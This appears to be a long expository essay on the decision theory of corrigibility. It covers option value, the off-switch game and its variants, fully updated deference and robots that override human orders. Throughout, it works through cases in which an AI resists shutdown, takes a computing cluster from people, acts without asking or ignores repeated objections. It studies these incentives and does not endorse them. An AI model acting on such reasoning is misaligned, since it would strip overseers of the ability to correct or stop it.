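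The highest of k such draws is k/(k + 1) on average. If the AI will learn the utilities after it has chosen to stay on, staying on is worth n/(n + 1), while shutting down is worth 1/2. If it asks first, it can pick the best of all n + 1 outcomes. Asking before it acts is therefore worth

(n + 1)/(n + 2) − n/(n + 1) = 1/((n + 1)(n + 2))

This is 0.05 when n is 3 and about 0.0001 when n is 99. (The earlier calculation for the computing cluster has the same form, except that n there included the outcome the AI gave up.)

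An AI that cannot learn the utilities later gains nothing by staying on, because every choice is worth 1/2. When n is 3, asking now is worth 4/5 − 1/2 = 0.3, six times as much as before. The next table also covers an AI that is unsure whether it will learn the utilities later.

| Chance of learning the utilities later | Worth of asking first, n = 3 | Worth of asking first, n = 99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
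| 50% | 0.175 | 0.245 |
| 90% | 0.075 | 0.049 |
| 100% | 0.05 | 0.0001 |

With 99 outcomes open, an AI's reason to ask before acquiring options comes almost entirely from the risk of never getting an answer. An AI that is confident it can always ask later therefore has almost no reason to ask first.

The calculation also assumes that the AI can't shut down later if it doesn't do so now. If it could still switch itself off after learning the utilities, staying on would keep all n + 1 outcomes open, and asking first would have no value.

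### Land that nobody can restore

Economists studied choices of this kind in the 1970s, in decisions about developing wild land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry in the same year, asked how the prospect of learning more should affect an irreversible decision. Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, give a simple version of the earlier model. A planner can develop a tract of land now, later or never, and development is permanent. The planner knows the benefits for the first period, but the second-period benefits depend on an unknown quantity θ, such as the usefulness of a wild plant.

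Write B₁(1) and B₂(1, θ) for the benefits in the two periods if the land is developed, and B₁(0) and B₂(0, θ) if it is wild. Developing now is worth B₁(1) + E[B₂(1, θ)], whatever the planner learns afterwards. Leaving the land wild is worth B₁(0) plus the value of the second-period choice. A planner who will know θ by then can expect E[max(B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ))] from that choice. One who will learn nothing can expect only the larger of the two averages. The difference is the option value of leaving the land wild:

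E[max(B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ))] − max(E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)])

It is never negative, for the same reason that free information never lowers expected utility.

Fisher and Hanemann apply this to a wild perennial relative of corn that grows in the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico. In their partly hypothetical figures, the expected future benefit is $3.111 billion from developing the land and only $0.763 billion from preserving it. But preservation could turn out to be worth far more than expected, and the option value is $0.328 billion. A planner who ignores the prospect of learning will develop the land if that has any first-period advantage, while one who considers it will develop only if the advantage exceeds $0.328 billion.

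The formula again gives the value of perfect information, this time for the second-period choice. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, shows that this option value can differ from the value of information in the whole decision, because it assumes that the planner has left the land wild. If developing had a first-period advantage of $1 billion, the planner would develop at once and later research would be worth nothing, but the option value would still be $0.328 billion.

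Economists often call this quantity quasi-option value, to distinguish it from an older idea that depends on risk aversion. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, treats it as equivalent to the value of postponing an investment, which Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck had analysed for firms. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes the two. Quasi-option value is the value of learning if the land stays wild, whereas the Dixit–Pindyck value is the net value of keeping it wild when learning is possible. If developing the corn land had a first-period advantage of $0.1 billion, the quasi-option value would be $0.328 billion and the Dixit–Pindyck value $0.228 billion.

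For the AI with three outcomes open, the option value of staying on is 3/4 − 1/2 = 0.25. Asking before it acts would add 0.05, for a total of 0.3. With 99 outcomes open, almost all of the total is option value.

According to the OECD, quasi-option value requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. Fisher and Hanemann also assume that the planner learns just as much whether or not anyone develops the land, and they call this assumption very important. It is reasonable if the information comes from laboratory research on a plant, but less so if it comes from people, who may stop answering an AI that has refused to shut down.

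The result is also less certain when the decision is not all or nothing. Hanemann notes that some of his conclusions need modification if the planner can develop part of the land, and Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, say it is unresolved which benefit functions preserve the advice to delay. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that the advice holds more widely than economists had recognised, and that it holds whenever information is worth more to a more flexible decision maker. The advice can fail if the decision maker is very unwilling to trade benefits in one period for benefits in another.

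### Preference for flexibility

*A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (Kreps, 1979) considers an agent that chooses a menu now and picks one item from it later. A diner who doesn't yet know which dish they will want might prefer a menu with both chicken and fish to a menu with either alone, while a diner who already knows would gain nothing from the second dish. Kreps proves that if adding items to a menu never makes it worse for the agent, then under certain further conditions the agent chooses as if it were uncertain about its future tastes. It rates each menu by adding up the value of the menu's best item under each possible taste.

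An AI that expects to learn its values rates its options in the same way, even if having more options isn't good in itself under any of its hypotheses about those values. There can be just one valuable thing under each hypothesis, as long as it isn't the same thing under all of them.

Kreps later reinterpreted the model as one of unforeseen contingencies, in which the agent wants flexibility because something might happen that it hasn't thought of. On that reading, an AI that suspected its list of value hypotheses was incomplete would have a further reason to keep its options open. Humility alone might therefore not hold an AI back, because an AI that doubted its own list might want more resources as a precaution.

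*Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) extends the model to agents that sometimes prefer commitment. A dieter, for example, may choose a restaurant that serves no dessert. Similarly, an AI could prefer fewer options if it expected to misuse the extra ones, or if its principals did not want it to have them. Kreps's condition that a larger menu is never worse rules out both cases.

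### Games in which the human speaks later

Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), describes a delayed specification assistance game, in which the assistant expects to learn the reward function later. The human reveals the whole function at a random time, and the assistant learns nothing about it until then. Turner compares the assistant to a driver who waits between passengers near many likely customers, and to an empty restaurant that prepares for several possible orders.

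After the human speaks, the assistant should follow the best policy for the reward function it has heard. Turner proves that the assistant's expected value from the start is the discounted mean reward it collects while waiting plus the discounted POWER of the state it is in when the human speaks. POWER is how well the assistant can do from that state, on average across its hypotheses. Only POWER matters if every state has the same mean reward, as before, and only mean reward matters if every state has the same POWER.

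When the human has a fixed chance p of speaking at each step, the assistant can plan as if it already had a known reward function. The reward for each state is

(1 − p) × its mean reward + p × the average optimal value from it

and the discount rate is (1 − p)γ instead of γ.

We can apply this to two of the states used earlier to illustrate POWER, with uniform rewards and a γ of 0.9. A state that the assistant can never leave is worth 5. If the assistant waits in a state where it can either stay for good or move to one neighbour and stay there, waiting there is worth 6.36 when p is 0.5, 5.79 when p is 0.1 and 5.14 when p is 0.01. The extra option is worth much more to an assistant that expects to hear soon.

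Turner also rewrites the solution as mean reward minus a penalty, weighted by p/(1 − p), for losing the ability to achieve possible goals. This weight shrinks to 0 as p approaches 0, as the figures above suggest, although Turner mistakenly describes it in the dissertation as growing without limit.

*Utility uncertainty vs expected information gain*, a forum post, argues that safety proposals should rely on how much an agent expects to learn about its utility function instead of how uncertain it is. This correction is useful, but an agent that expects to learn may be careful only to protect its own options. In the n-outcome example, the AI that is sure to learn later has the strongest reason to stay on and the weakest reason to ask first.

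In Turner's game, the human's moves only convey information and never affect the world, so the assistant cannot take anything from the human. The assistant's actions also do not affect when the human speaks. Turner warns that outside the model, an agent seeking POWER may stop people from correcting it, or may move so far away that they can no longer easily reach it.

### Fully updated deference

*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* explains Yudkowsky's "problem of fully updated deference" for a general audience. The problem applies similar reasoning to an off-switch, in response to the hope that an AI unsure of its values will let people switch it off because they know more about those values than it does.

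That hope can be correct in a simple case. Suppose an AI has three equally likely value hypotheses, and each favours a different use of the world's resources. If it picks one use, it gets 1 if it guessed right and 0 otherwise, for an average of 1/3. A compromise is worth 0.5 under all three. If the AI shuts down, people will pursue the right goal less skilfully than it could but still achieve 0.7, so shutting down is its best choice.

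This holds only if no single outcome does well under every hypothesis. If the compromise were worth 0.8, the AI would produce it and ignore the off-switch.

Yudkowsky objects that the AI could instead avoid shutdown, observe people until it knows which hypothesis is right, and then optimise for that one. If this policy is worth 0.95 after accounting for the delay, it beats shutting down. The AI can work this out while it is still unsure, so it already has a reason to resist shutdown, because shutting down would give up the option of acting on what it will learn.

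Designers might try to remove this option by making the AI believe it cannot learn its values from people. But the AI deferred because it expected people to do well under whichever hypothesis was right. If they behave differently depending on which is right, the AI can learn from their behaviour. If they behave the same way under all of them and still do well, they must have found a good compromise, and a more capable AI could probably find a better one.

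The comparison also leaves out what people could do after a shutdown. They might correct the AI's mistakes and restart it, or build a better one. If the AI expected the result to be worth 0.97, it would let them switch it off. But it would expect this only if it thought people could correct something that it could not correct by observing them for longer. Yudkowsky thinks the hard part is getting an AI to believe this, since an AI normally trusts the conclusions it will reach after seeing more evidence.

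Ivan Vendrov, who defends the use of uncertainty in AI alignment, replies much as Russell does that none of the three hypotheses in Yudkowsky's example is the true human utility function. He argues that if the true function is on the list and the AI's beliefs are accurate, the AI is right to resist shutdown, because shutting it down really would leave people worse off. If its beliefs are inaccurate, Vendrov considers that a serious but different problem, which could arise if developers select AI systems more for their ability to get things done than for the accuracy of their beliefs.

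Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, thinks the argument does show that uncertainty doesn't provide a fallback if researchers get value learning wrong. Many researchers don't expect to specify correctly how an AI should learn values, so they want it to accept correction. But once an AI has learned the wrong values from all the evidence, it will have no further reason to defer. Christiano still sees room for optimism if that point is a long way off, or if cognitive science can improve models of human values as quickly as AI advances. He also thinks realistic uncertainty is very unlikely to lead an AI to kill everyone, since people obviously don't want that.

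Rohin Shah doesn't mind an AI refusing to shut down, provided that its values and its way of learning are right. In a comment on the same forum post about information gain, he calls such a system "aligned but not corrigible", meaning it does what is good for people but doesn't let them correct it. Elsewhere he compares it to parents whose toddler angrily wishes they were dead. He also thinks a superintelligent AI with billions of years ahead of it would investigate human values very thoroughly. In his view, it should be willing to spend a thousand years learning one bit of information if there were more than a one-in-a-million chance that this would double the value of the future. But he warns that a small mistake in how such a system interprets people could have very bad results.

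Shah's calculation is a good reason to expect the AI to keep learning, but not to expect it to learn *before* taking control. An AI could take over first and then spend its thousand years studying people. By its own standards, it would lose little by waiting to learn, as long as taking over did not destroy the evidence it needed.

In the published exchange, Russell replies that if the AI ended up with a utility function that gave people 99.9 per cent of the best result they could have, they would still probably be much better off than without its help. Yudkowsky expects a far larger error. The AI's own estimate of the error matters too, because an AI that is wrongly confident in its way of learning will still expect to do better by staying on.

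### Whose options the AI keeps open

Option value began as an argument for protecting wild land, and it can also restrain an AI. Suppose other teams have left data on the cluster, and deleting them now would free space worth 2 points to the AI's project now and 6 later, for a total of 8. There is a 15 per cent chance that people will turn out to need the data, which would make keeping them worth 30 points. If the AI expects to learn nothing more, the most it can get by waiting is the 6 points from deleting the data later, so it deletes them now. If it expects to learn in time whether people need them, waiting is worth 0.15 × 30 + 0.85 × 6 = 9.6, so it leaves them alone without asking anyone.

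Turner's experiments test the same kind of restraint in small grid worlds. Turner gave two agents the same goal but penalised one of them for changing what it could achieve. After ten of the twenty steps, Turner scored both agents on how well they could pursue a reward function they had not seen. In a world where the side effect was pushing a crate irreversibly into a corner, the penalised agent did better on 78 per cent of 1,000 random reward functions. In a world where the side effect was bumping into a person, it did better on only 49 per cent, and Turner does not know why the results differ. When the new reward function specifically penalised the side effect, the penalised agent did much better in both worlds.

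The advice changes when the AI and other people want the same machines. Suppose the cluster can produce any of four outcomes, with independent utilities uniform between 0 and 1. The best is worth 0.8 on average, and one chosen at random is worth 0.5. People know which is best, but they produce it only 70 per cent of the time and otherwise get a random one, so leaving the cluster with them is worth 0.71. If the AI thinks it has a 95 per cent chance of learning which outcome is best, and is sure it can then produce that outcome, it will value taking the cluster at 0.785.

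The AI would therefore take the cluster from people to give them more of what they want. Asking them which of the four outcomes is best wouldn't stop it, because it would expect to do better than they would at any of them. But if people would refuse to talk to it after it took the cluster, and its chance of learning which outcome is best fell below 70 per cent, it would leave the cluster with them.

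The AI and its principals may also disagree about which choice is irreversible. The AI sees shutdown as the loss of everything it could do later. Its principals may consider shutdown the cautious choice, because they can switch the AI back on but may never be able to remove one that has become powerful enough. If the AI expects them to restart it whenever that would be useful, shutdown rules out very little, and the AI loses most of its reason to resist.

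| What the AI assumes | What option value advises |
|---|---|
| It will learn its values whatever it does, and nobody else needs the resources | Acquire options now and ask later |
| It will learn its values in time, but an action would destroy something people may need | Leave it alone until it has learned |
| People will stop informing it if it acts without permission | Ask first, or leave the resources with them |
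| It will learn nothing more unless it asks now | Ask now if the answer could change the choice; keeping options open adds nothing |
| People want the same resources, and it expects to use them better by people's own standards | Take them |
| People can restart it after a shutdown, and would do so if it were useful | Accept shutdown, since this closes off little |

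## What it is worth to wait for a human veto

Much of the hope that an uncertain AI would let people stop it comes from a theorem about a very small game. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot considering a single action. The robot can act at once, bypassing the human (for example, by disabling its off switch), switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

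The action is worth U to the human, and switching off is worth 0. The human knows U. The robot tries to get her as much value as possible, but it has only a probability distribution over U.

### The value of waiting

A rational human allows the action if U is positive and vetoes it if U is negative, so a robot that waits can expect E[max(U, 0)]. A robot that doesn't wait must rely on its average estimate, and the best it can expect is the larger of E[U] and 0. Waiting is therefore worth

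E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

This is the value of perfect information for a choice between two actions, acting and switching off. It is never negative, so the robot can't do better by bypassing a rational human. It is positive if the robot thinks U could be either above or below zero.

The human tells the robot only whether the action is better than doing nothing, not how much better. But a robot with just two options doesn't need the exact figure, so her yes or no is worth as much to it as knowing U.

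A veto can be worth less than an open question when the AI has more options. In the earlier example, the AI could take the computing cluster by stopping either of two teams' jobs, and asking which team to stop was worth 5 points. Suppose the AI can only propose stopping the first team and accept a yes or no. It has an even chance of a yes, which earns 10 points. If the answer is no, it carries on without the cluster and earns 5. The average is 7.5 points, so waiting for the veto is worth only 2.5.

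The human's choice must also depend on U. If she pressed the switch at random, the robot could always do at least as well by choosing for itself as by waiting.

### How good the action is, and whether it is good

Suppose U is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 3. Its average is 1, so a robot that couldn't wait would act. The human would veto the action a quarter of the time, and each veto would prevent an average loss of 0.5. Waiting is therefore worth 0.125, which matches the formula's 1.125 − 1.

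Now suppose U is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5. The average is still 1 and the robot is still uncertain, but the human would never veto the action because U is always positive. Both terms of the formula equal 1, so waiting is worth 0. It would still be worth 0 if U could be as high as 1,000.

So the robot has a reason to wait only if it is uncertain whether the action is good at all, not just how good it is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that the more uncertain an agent is, the stronger its incentive to preserve its off switch. This is true of the normal distributions in their examples, which give some probability to every value of U, however bad. But under a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation as the second case, waiting would be worth only about 0.00002, which almost any delay would outweigh.

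When the action is acquiring resources, U is how much better it is to take them than to leave them. Waiting for a veto is then worth as much as asking was in the earlier examples. It is worth nothing when all three hypotheses favour taking the cluster, and 0.9 when one hypothesis, with a probability of 0.02, opposes it.

An AI also has less reason to wait if people can only switch it off than if they can veto the particular thing it wants to take. Suppose that under one hypothesis, which has a probability of 0.2, taking the cluster is worth 3 and carrying on without it is worth 5, while all the other hypotheses strongly favour taking it. Asking permission to take the cluster is then worth 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. But if people can only switch the AI off, and this is worth 0, they will let it take the cluster even if that one hypothesis is true, so waiting for them is worth nothing.

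### When the human makes mistakes

When the human can make mistakes, a robot that would otherwise act gains by waiting only if the actions she would veto are bad on average. The next table assumes that she is equally likely to be wrong whether the action is good or bad.

| How often the human is wrong | Worth of waiting, U from −1 to 3 | Worth of waiting, U from 0.5 to 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.125 | 0 |
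| 5% | 0.0625 | −0.05 |
| 10% | 0 | −0.10 |
| 20% | −0.125 | −0.20 |

In the first case, the robot should wait if she is wrong less than 10 per cent of the time. In the second, every veto would be a mistake, so any chance of one makes waiting worse than acting. An AI whose hypotheses all favour taking the cluster is therefore indifferent to waiting for a perfect judge, but has a reason not to wait for an ordinary person, who might veto by mistake.

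People would sometimes want a robot to reason this way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not let the child switch it off.

They also consider a human who makes more mistakes when less is at stake. She allows the action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a higher β means more mistakes. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, work out exactly when a robot should wait for her. If its beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, waiting is at least as good as the alternatives when

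|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β)

A fairly confident robot should wait only for a very reliable human. If μ and σ are both 1, the robot should wait as long as β is no more than 0.5. At that limit, the human would wrongly veto an action worth 1 about 12 per cent of the time. If μ is still 1 but σ is only 0.5, β must be no more than 0.125, and at that limit she would wrongly veto such an action only about once in 3,000 times.

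In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) drop the assumption that the robot's beliefs are normally distributed and allow any pattern of human error. They find that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics.

Designers could try to make a robot wait by giving it more uncertainty than the evidence supports. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, this made the robot less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from. The robot still wouldn't wait if the extra uncertainty were only about how large a benefit would be.

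### Deferring and learning

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives an example in which a very small amount of human error is enough to remove an AI's reason to wait. An AI assistant, Rob, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and 90. Booking at once has an expected value of 40. If Alice's answer is always right, proposing the hotel and waiting has an expected value of 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, so Rob waits.

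But Rob may mishear Alice, or she may be lying or deceiving herself about what she wants. If the answer Rob receives is wrong with probability ε, waiting is worth 40.5 − 41ε. If ε is above about 1.2 per cent, Rob does better by booking without asking.

This is consistent with Good's theorem that free information never lowers expected utility, because a robot that defers must obey the answer, while one that only learns the answer can still go ahead after a "no". If ε is 2 per cent, deferring has an expected value of 39.68, compared with 40 for listening to Alice and then deciding, because Rob would book the hotel whatever she said.

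The same difference appears in the cluster example with the 2 per cent dissenting hypothesis. Listening to a principal who was right 80 per cent of the time made no difference to the AI's score, but promising to obey that principal would lower it by about 0.23 points. An AI might therefore be willing to ask people for their views but not to give them a veto.

The original theorem also assumes that the robot maximises expected utility and, like Good's theorem, that it is certain to update by Bayes' rule. Another reason to doubt such certainty, Neth adds, is that exact updating is computationally intractable in general. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case, instead of maximising expected utility, may avoid free information because it could be misleading. The theorem also doesn't cover agents that don't assign precise probabilities or that leave some options unranked.

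Neth accepts that Rob is right to ignore Alice if her answer is probably a mistake and his initial beliefs about her preferences are reasonable. But the point of the off-switch game was to avoid having to specify people's preferences correctly, and it may be just as hard to specify good initial beliefs about them. The stakes could also be much higher than in a hotel booking. Neth borrows Russell's example of an AI with a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. If the AI is confident enough that people would approve, and doubts that it would understand their answer, it may go ahead without asking.

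Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, is more optimistic about what people's objections can achieve. A request to shut down is credible evidence that carrying on could be catastrophic, especially if people can say how worried they are. An AI that would otherwise prefer to keep running may therefore prefer to stop when asked. In Thorstad's view, anyone who expects the AI to resist must explain why it would be so badly confused about human preferences, or so unconcerned with them.

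That reply is strong when the AI already thinks its plan might be catastrophic, because a request can then make this hypothesis much more probable. The reply fails if every hypothesis favours the plan. People also need to learn about the plan in time to object, and they may not if the AI sees no point in proposing it.

### When the AI knows things the human doesn't

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2025), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop the assumption that the human knows everything relevant. In their main example, an AI writes code to delete files on a person's computer. Only the person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the AI knows whether it has written legacy or modern code. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

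| Her system | Running legacy code | Running modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always asks before running code, the human should refuse on version 1.0 of the system, where running unknown code is worth −1 on average, and agree on version 2.0, where it is worth 2. This gives an expected payoff of 1. Running legacy code without asking, and asking only about modern code, raises the expected payoff to 1.75. The human is perfectly rational and wants the same thing as the AI, but if the AI asked about legacy code, she would refuse it on version 1.0, where it works.

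Giving the human more information can make the AI ask less. In a variant where her version number is 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, the AI asks about both kinds of code if she can see only the first digit. If she can see the whole number, the best plan is for the AI to run one kind of code without asking. The expected payoff rises from 1 to about 1.33 because her extra information allows a more precise plan.

If the AI can tell her everything it has observed, it can always defer without lowering the expected payoff. In the file example, she would then allow only the combinations that work, which gives an expected payoff of 2. But a limited ability to communicate can make the AI defer less. The next table adapts an example from the full version of *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, with one payoff raised slightly to break a tie. The human sees the row, the AI sees the column, all twelve cells are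 equally likely, and not acting is again worth 0.

| What the human sees | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 10 | −20 | −2 |
| Row 2 | −20 | 10 | −2 |
| Row 3 | −20 | −20 | 3 |
| Row 4 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

If the AI can't send any message with its proposal, it should always wait. The human then approves only in row 4, for an expected payoff of 5. If it can attach one of two labels, it should use them to tell her whether it has seen X or Y, and act without asking when it sees Z. The expected payoff is then 6.58, compared with 6.5 for the best plan in which it always waits. With three labels, it can tell her exactly what it has seen, and it should once again always wait, for an expected payoff of 6.92.

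Garber and colleagues warn that the plan with the highest payoff may not be the one people should want, since the payoff may leave out some of what they care about. If an AI's principals didn't understand the technical details and it took the cluster without asking them for that reason, it could be maximising the project's results while ignoring their wish to make the decision.

An AI can also fail to ask because it expects people to approve something harmful. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a warehouse robot about to take an item from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a shelf bracket will give way, which would make the action worth −840 to the operator, but she can't see the damage. She thinks there is a 30 per cent chance of such a fault and a 70 per cent chance that the action is worth 430, so its expected value to her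 is 49 and she would approve it.

The robot in this model can go ahead or ask, but it can't cancel the action on its own, and asking lowers the payoff by 100. Since it expects the human to approve, it doesn't ask, and the shelf collapses. If both of them understood that the robot asks only when it has found a fault, she would stop it when it asked. So whether a question is worth asking can depend on what the human will infer from being asked.

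### More rounds and more agents

The original game has only one round, and the robot loses nothing by waiting. Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, extend it to 100 rounds. The robot proposes an action worth −1, and the human tells it to shut down. But another action is worth 1, so the robot does better by staying on and proposing that one next. Freedman and Gleave solve this by letting the human also reply "wait", so that she orders a shutdown only when nothing else is worth proposing. A robot that sees many such orders can also learn from them. If questions take up her time, the robot will skip minor ones, which may be useful in a household robot that would otherwise ask before picking up every mug.

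Another limit, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge, is that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. Any other source would bring back the problem of fully updated deference.

Agrawal and colleagues study groups of AI agents. If the value of acting together is the sum of the values of the agents' separate actions, the group will wait whenever each agent would wait on its own. In several other cases it won't, so testing agents one at a time may not show what they will do together.

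*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) restores deference in the partially observable game by giving the agent five separate utility functions in strict order of priority. Deference to people comes before performance on the task, so the agent won't give up any deference for a better result. It would wait for permission to take the cluster even if it were certain that taking it was best for the project.

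## Robots that override objections they judge mistaken

People can also object without being asked. Suppose a principal notices that the AI is about to take the computing cluster and tells it not to. An AI that infers people's preferences treats this order as evidence about what they value. It then does whatever looks best given all its evidence, which may not be what she ordered.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies when such a robot obeys. At each step, a human orders the robot to take one of several actions, and the robot decides whether to obey. As in an assistance game, the human and the robot share a reward that only the human knows. Each action's reward is a weighted sum of its features, and the robot infers the weights, θ, from the human's orders.

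The human is noisily rational, as in the off-switch game. She orders each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/β), where Q is the action's value to her and a higher β means more mistakes. If one of two actions is better by 1 point, she orders it 73 per cent of the time when β is 1 and 62 per cent when β is 2.

Milli and colleagues define a robot's obedience as the probability that it follows an order. They define its autonomy advantage as how much more reward it can expect than a robot that always obeys. A robot can have this advantage only if it sometimes disobeys.

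By Theorem 1, the best robot acts on the average of θ given all the orders so far, and its autonomy advantage is never negative. By Theorem 2, any robot whose estimate of θ converges on the truth eventually gains the largest possible advantage, and by then it obeys only the orders that are in fact best. By Theorem 3, the best robot always obeys if and only if the human never makes a mistake.

A robot that knows people make mistakes will therefore treat their objections as mistakes when its other evidence outweighs them. In the earlier example with a 2 per cent dissenting hypothesis, the AI ignored one objection from a fairly reliable principal, but a second, independent objection stopped it.

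### Orders that no hypothesis can justify

More objections don't always help, because a robot acting on inferred preferences never follows an order that is optimal under none of its hypotheses (Lemma 1 of the same paper). The robot takes the best action for its estimate of θ, so if no possible θ makes the ordered action best, no estimate will lead the robot to take it.

Milli and colleagues give an example in which three actions have features (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1), so they are worth −(θ₁ + θ₂), 0 and θ₁ + θ₂. The third action is best if θ₁ + θ₂ is positive, and the first is best if it is negative. The middle action is never better than both of the others, and it ties with them only if the sum is zero. If the middle action meant leaving everything as it is, a person could order it repeatedly and the robot would still take one of the other two, even if it had no idea which was right.

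The lemma assumes that the robot's estimate is always one of its hypotheses. This is true of an average if θ can take any value, as in the example, but it can be false if the robot has only a few hypotheses. In the earlier case where the AI could stop either of two teams' jobs, carrying on without the cluster had the highest expected utility, although it was best under neither hypothesis. An AI that averaged its hypotheses would therefore obey an order to carry on.

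There is no such exception if one particular way of taking the cluster is better, under every hypothesis, than leaving it, because it is then better on average too. The AI can then explain the order "Do not take the cluster" only as a mistake. The order may still make the AI think that taking the cluster is less valuable than it had supposed, but the AI will never conclude that taking it is wrong.

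Repeating the order can even be counterproductive. Milli and colleagues keep β fixed, but a robot could learn from people's orders how reliable they are. Suppose taking the cluster gains 6, 3 or 1 points under three equally likely hypotheses. The AI thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the principal's β is 1 and a 10 per cent chance that her orders are random. She then repeatedly tells it to leave the cluster alone.

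| Objections so far | Probability that her orders are random | Expected gain from taking the cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 3.33 |
| 1 | 34% | 2.02 |
| 2 | 53% | 2.26 |
| 3 | 68% | 2.59 |
| 5 | 88% | 3.06 |

The first objection lowers the AI's estimate of the gain, because a careful person is most likely to object by mistake when little is at stake. With each further objection, the AI considers it more likely that her orders are random. Random orders contain no information about her values, so the estimate rises back towards 3.33. The AI would take the cluster at every stage.

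The result changes if the AI also gives a probability of 0.02 to a hypothesis under which taking the cluster loses 45 points. One objection raises that probability to about 0.12, enough for the AI to leave the cluster alone. Five objections raise it to about 0.84, and the AI then considers it unlikely that her orders are random.

In the discussion below *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, Adam Gleave gives an everyday version of the problem. If an AI is convinced that you love vanilla ice cream and you ask for chocolate, it may decide that you are biased against admitting your plain tastes.

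### Models that leave out what people want

The first three theorems assume that the robot's model of people is right. Milli and colleagues also ran simulations with 10 actions, 10 features and a β of 2, drawing the human's weights and the actions' features at random. With a correct model, the robot became less obedient as it learned, until it followed only the best orders. When the human was less rational, the robot took longer to learn from her but eventually gained more from autonomy.

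When the robot's model lacked some of the features the human cared about, it disobeyed more than it should have and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Extra, irrelevant features made the robot more obedient than it would have been with the true model, but its advantage over an always-obedient robot still eventually reached the maximum. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving robots too many features rather than too few.

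Lemma 1 helps explain this. If the robot's model has only one feature, the best action has either the most or the least of that feature, so the robot can follow at most two of ten possible orders. With ten features, each of ten randomly drawn actions is best under some choice of weights, so the robot could follow any of the orders. But a richer model helps only if it covers what the person is objecting to. Extra features that describe research results would not help the AI understand an objection to how it got its machines.

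*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a single programming error can have the same effect. The human's θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ (either 2 or −50), and a safe action is worth 1. One robot in ten has the wrong sign in its reward function and believes the risky action is worth 2 + 52θ (either 2 or 54). This robot has the right probabilities for θ, but it does not know that its reward function may be wrong.

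The faulty robot rates the risky action best whatever θ is, so no order can change its choice. In 5 per cent of games the robot is faulty and θ is 1, and the human loses 50 points. These losses lower the average result by 2.5 points. Since no game is worth more than 2 points, the average is negative, and the human would be better off without the robot.

Adding a shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty robot ignores it. Carey then supposes that designers hard-code the robot to obey this one command. The human can now order the safe action and shut the robot down if it does anything else, which gives an average of 0.9. But the faulty robot will avoid the situation in which the command works if it can, because it knows that people sometimes give the command by mistake.

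Designers could offer the robot a large reward for shutting down, but then a robot with no fault would shut down too. They could instead compensate it for exactly what it would lose by shutting down. This works if avoiding the command leaves the robot slightly worse off, but fails if the robot gains slightly by avoiding it, for example by reusing the switch's hardware.

Carey chose the numbers so that one rare error would outweigh everything else, but the faulty robot would still ignore the human if less were at stake. The off-switch theorem doesn't apply to this robot because it assumes the robot has the right beliefs about θ. Carey argues that a robot could meet this condition in practice only by being uncertain about everything that might matter, which would take far too much computation. He would rather have a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately. The module should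 be able to override the rest of the system even if the reward function is wrong, and the system should have no incentive to remove it and a slight incentive to keep it. Carey thinks such a design is feasible, but he does not provide one.

The gap in a model can come from the system itself as well as from its designers. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) warns that a system that can modify itself may discard concepts, such as consent or harm, that contribute nothing to its measured performance. It would then treat people's corrections about those concepts as noise.

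### Noticing that something is missing

Milli and colleagues suggest that robots use a maximum-likelihood estimate, the θ that makes the human's orders most probable, regardless of the robot's earlier beliefs. They prove (Theorem 4) that a robot using this estimate and a limit on the size of the weights obeys the first order it receives whenever some θ makes that order best. It therefore obeys the first order if any robot that acts on inferred preferences would. A robot that uses the average of θ might not, because its earlier beliefs could outweigh the order.

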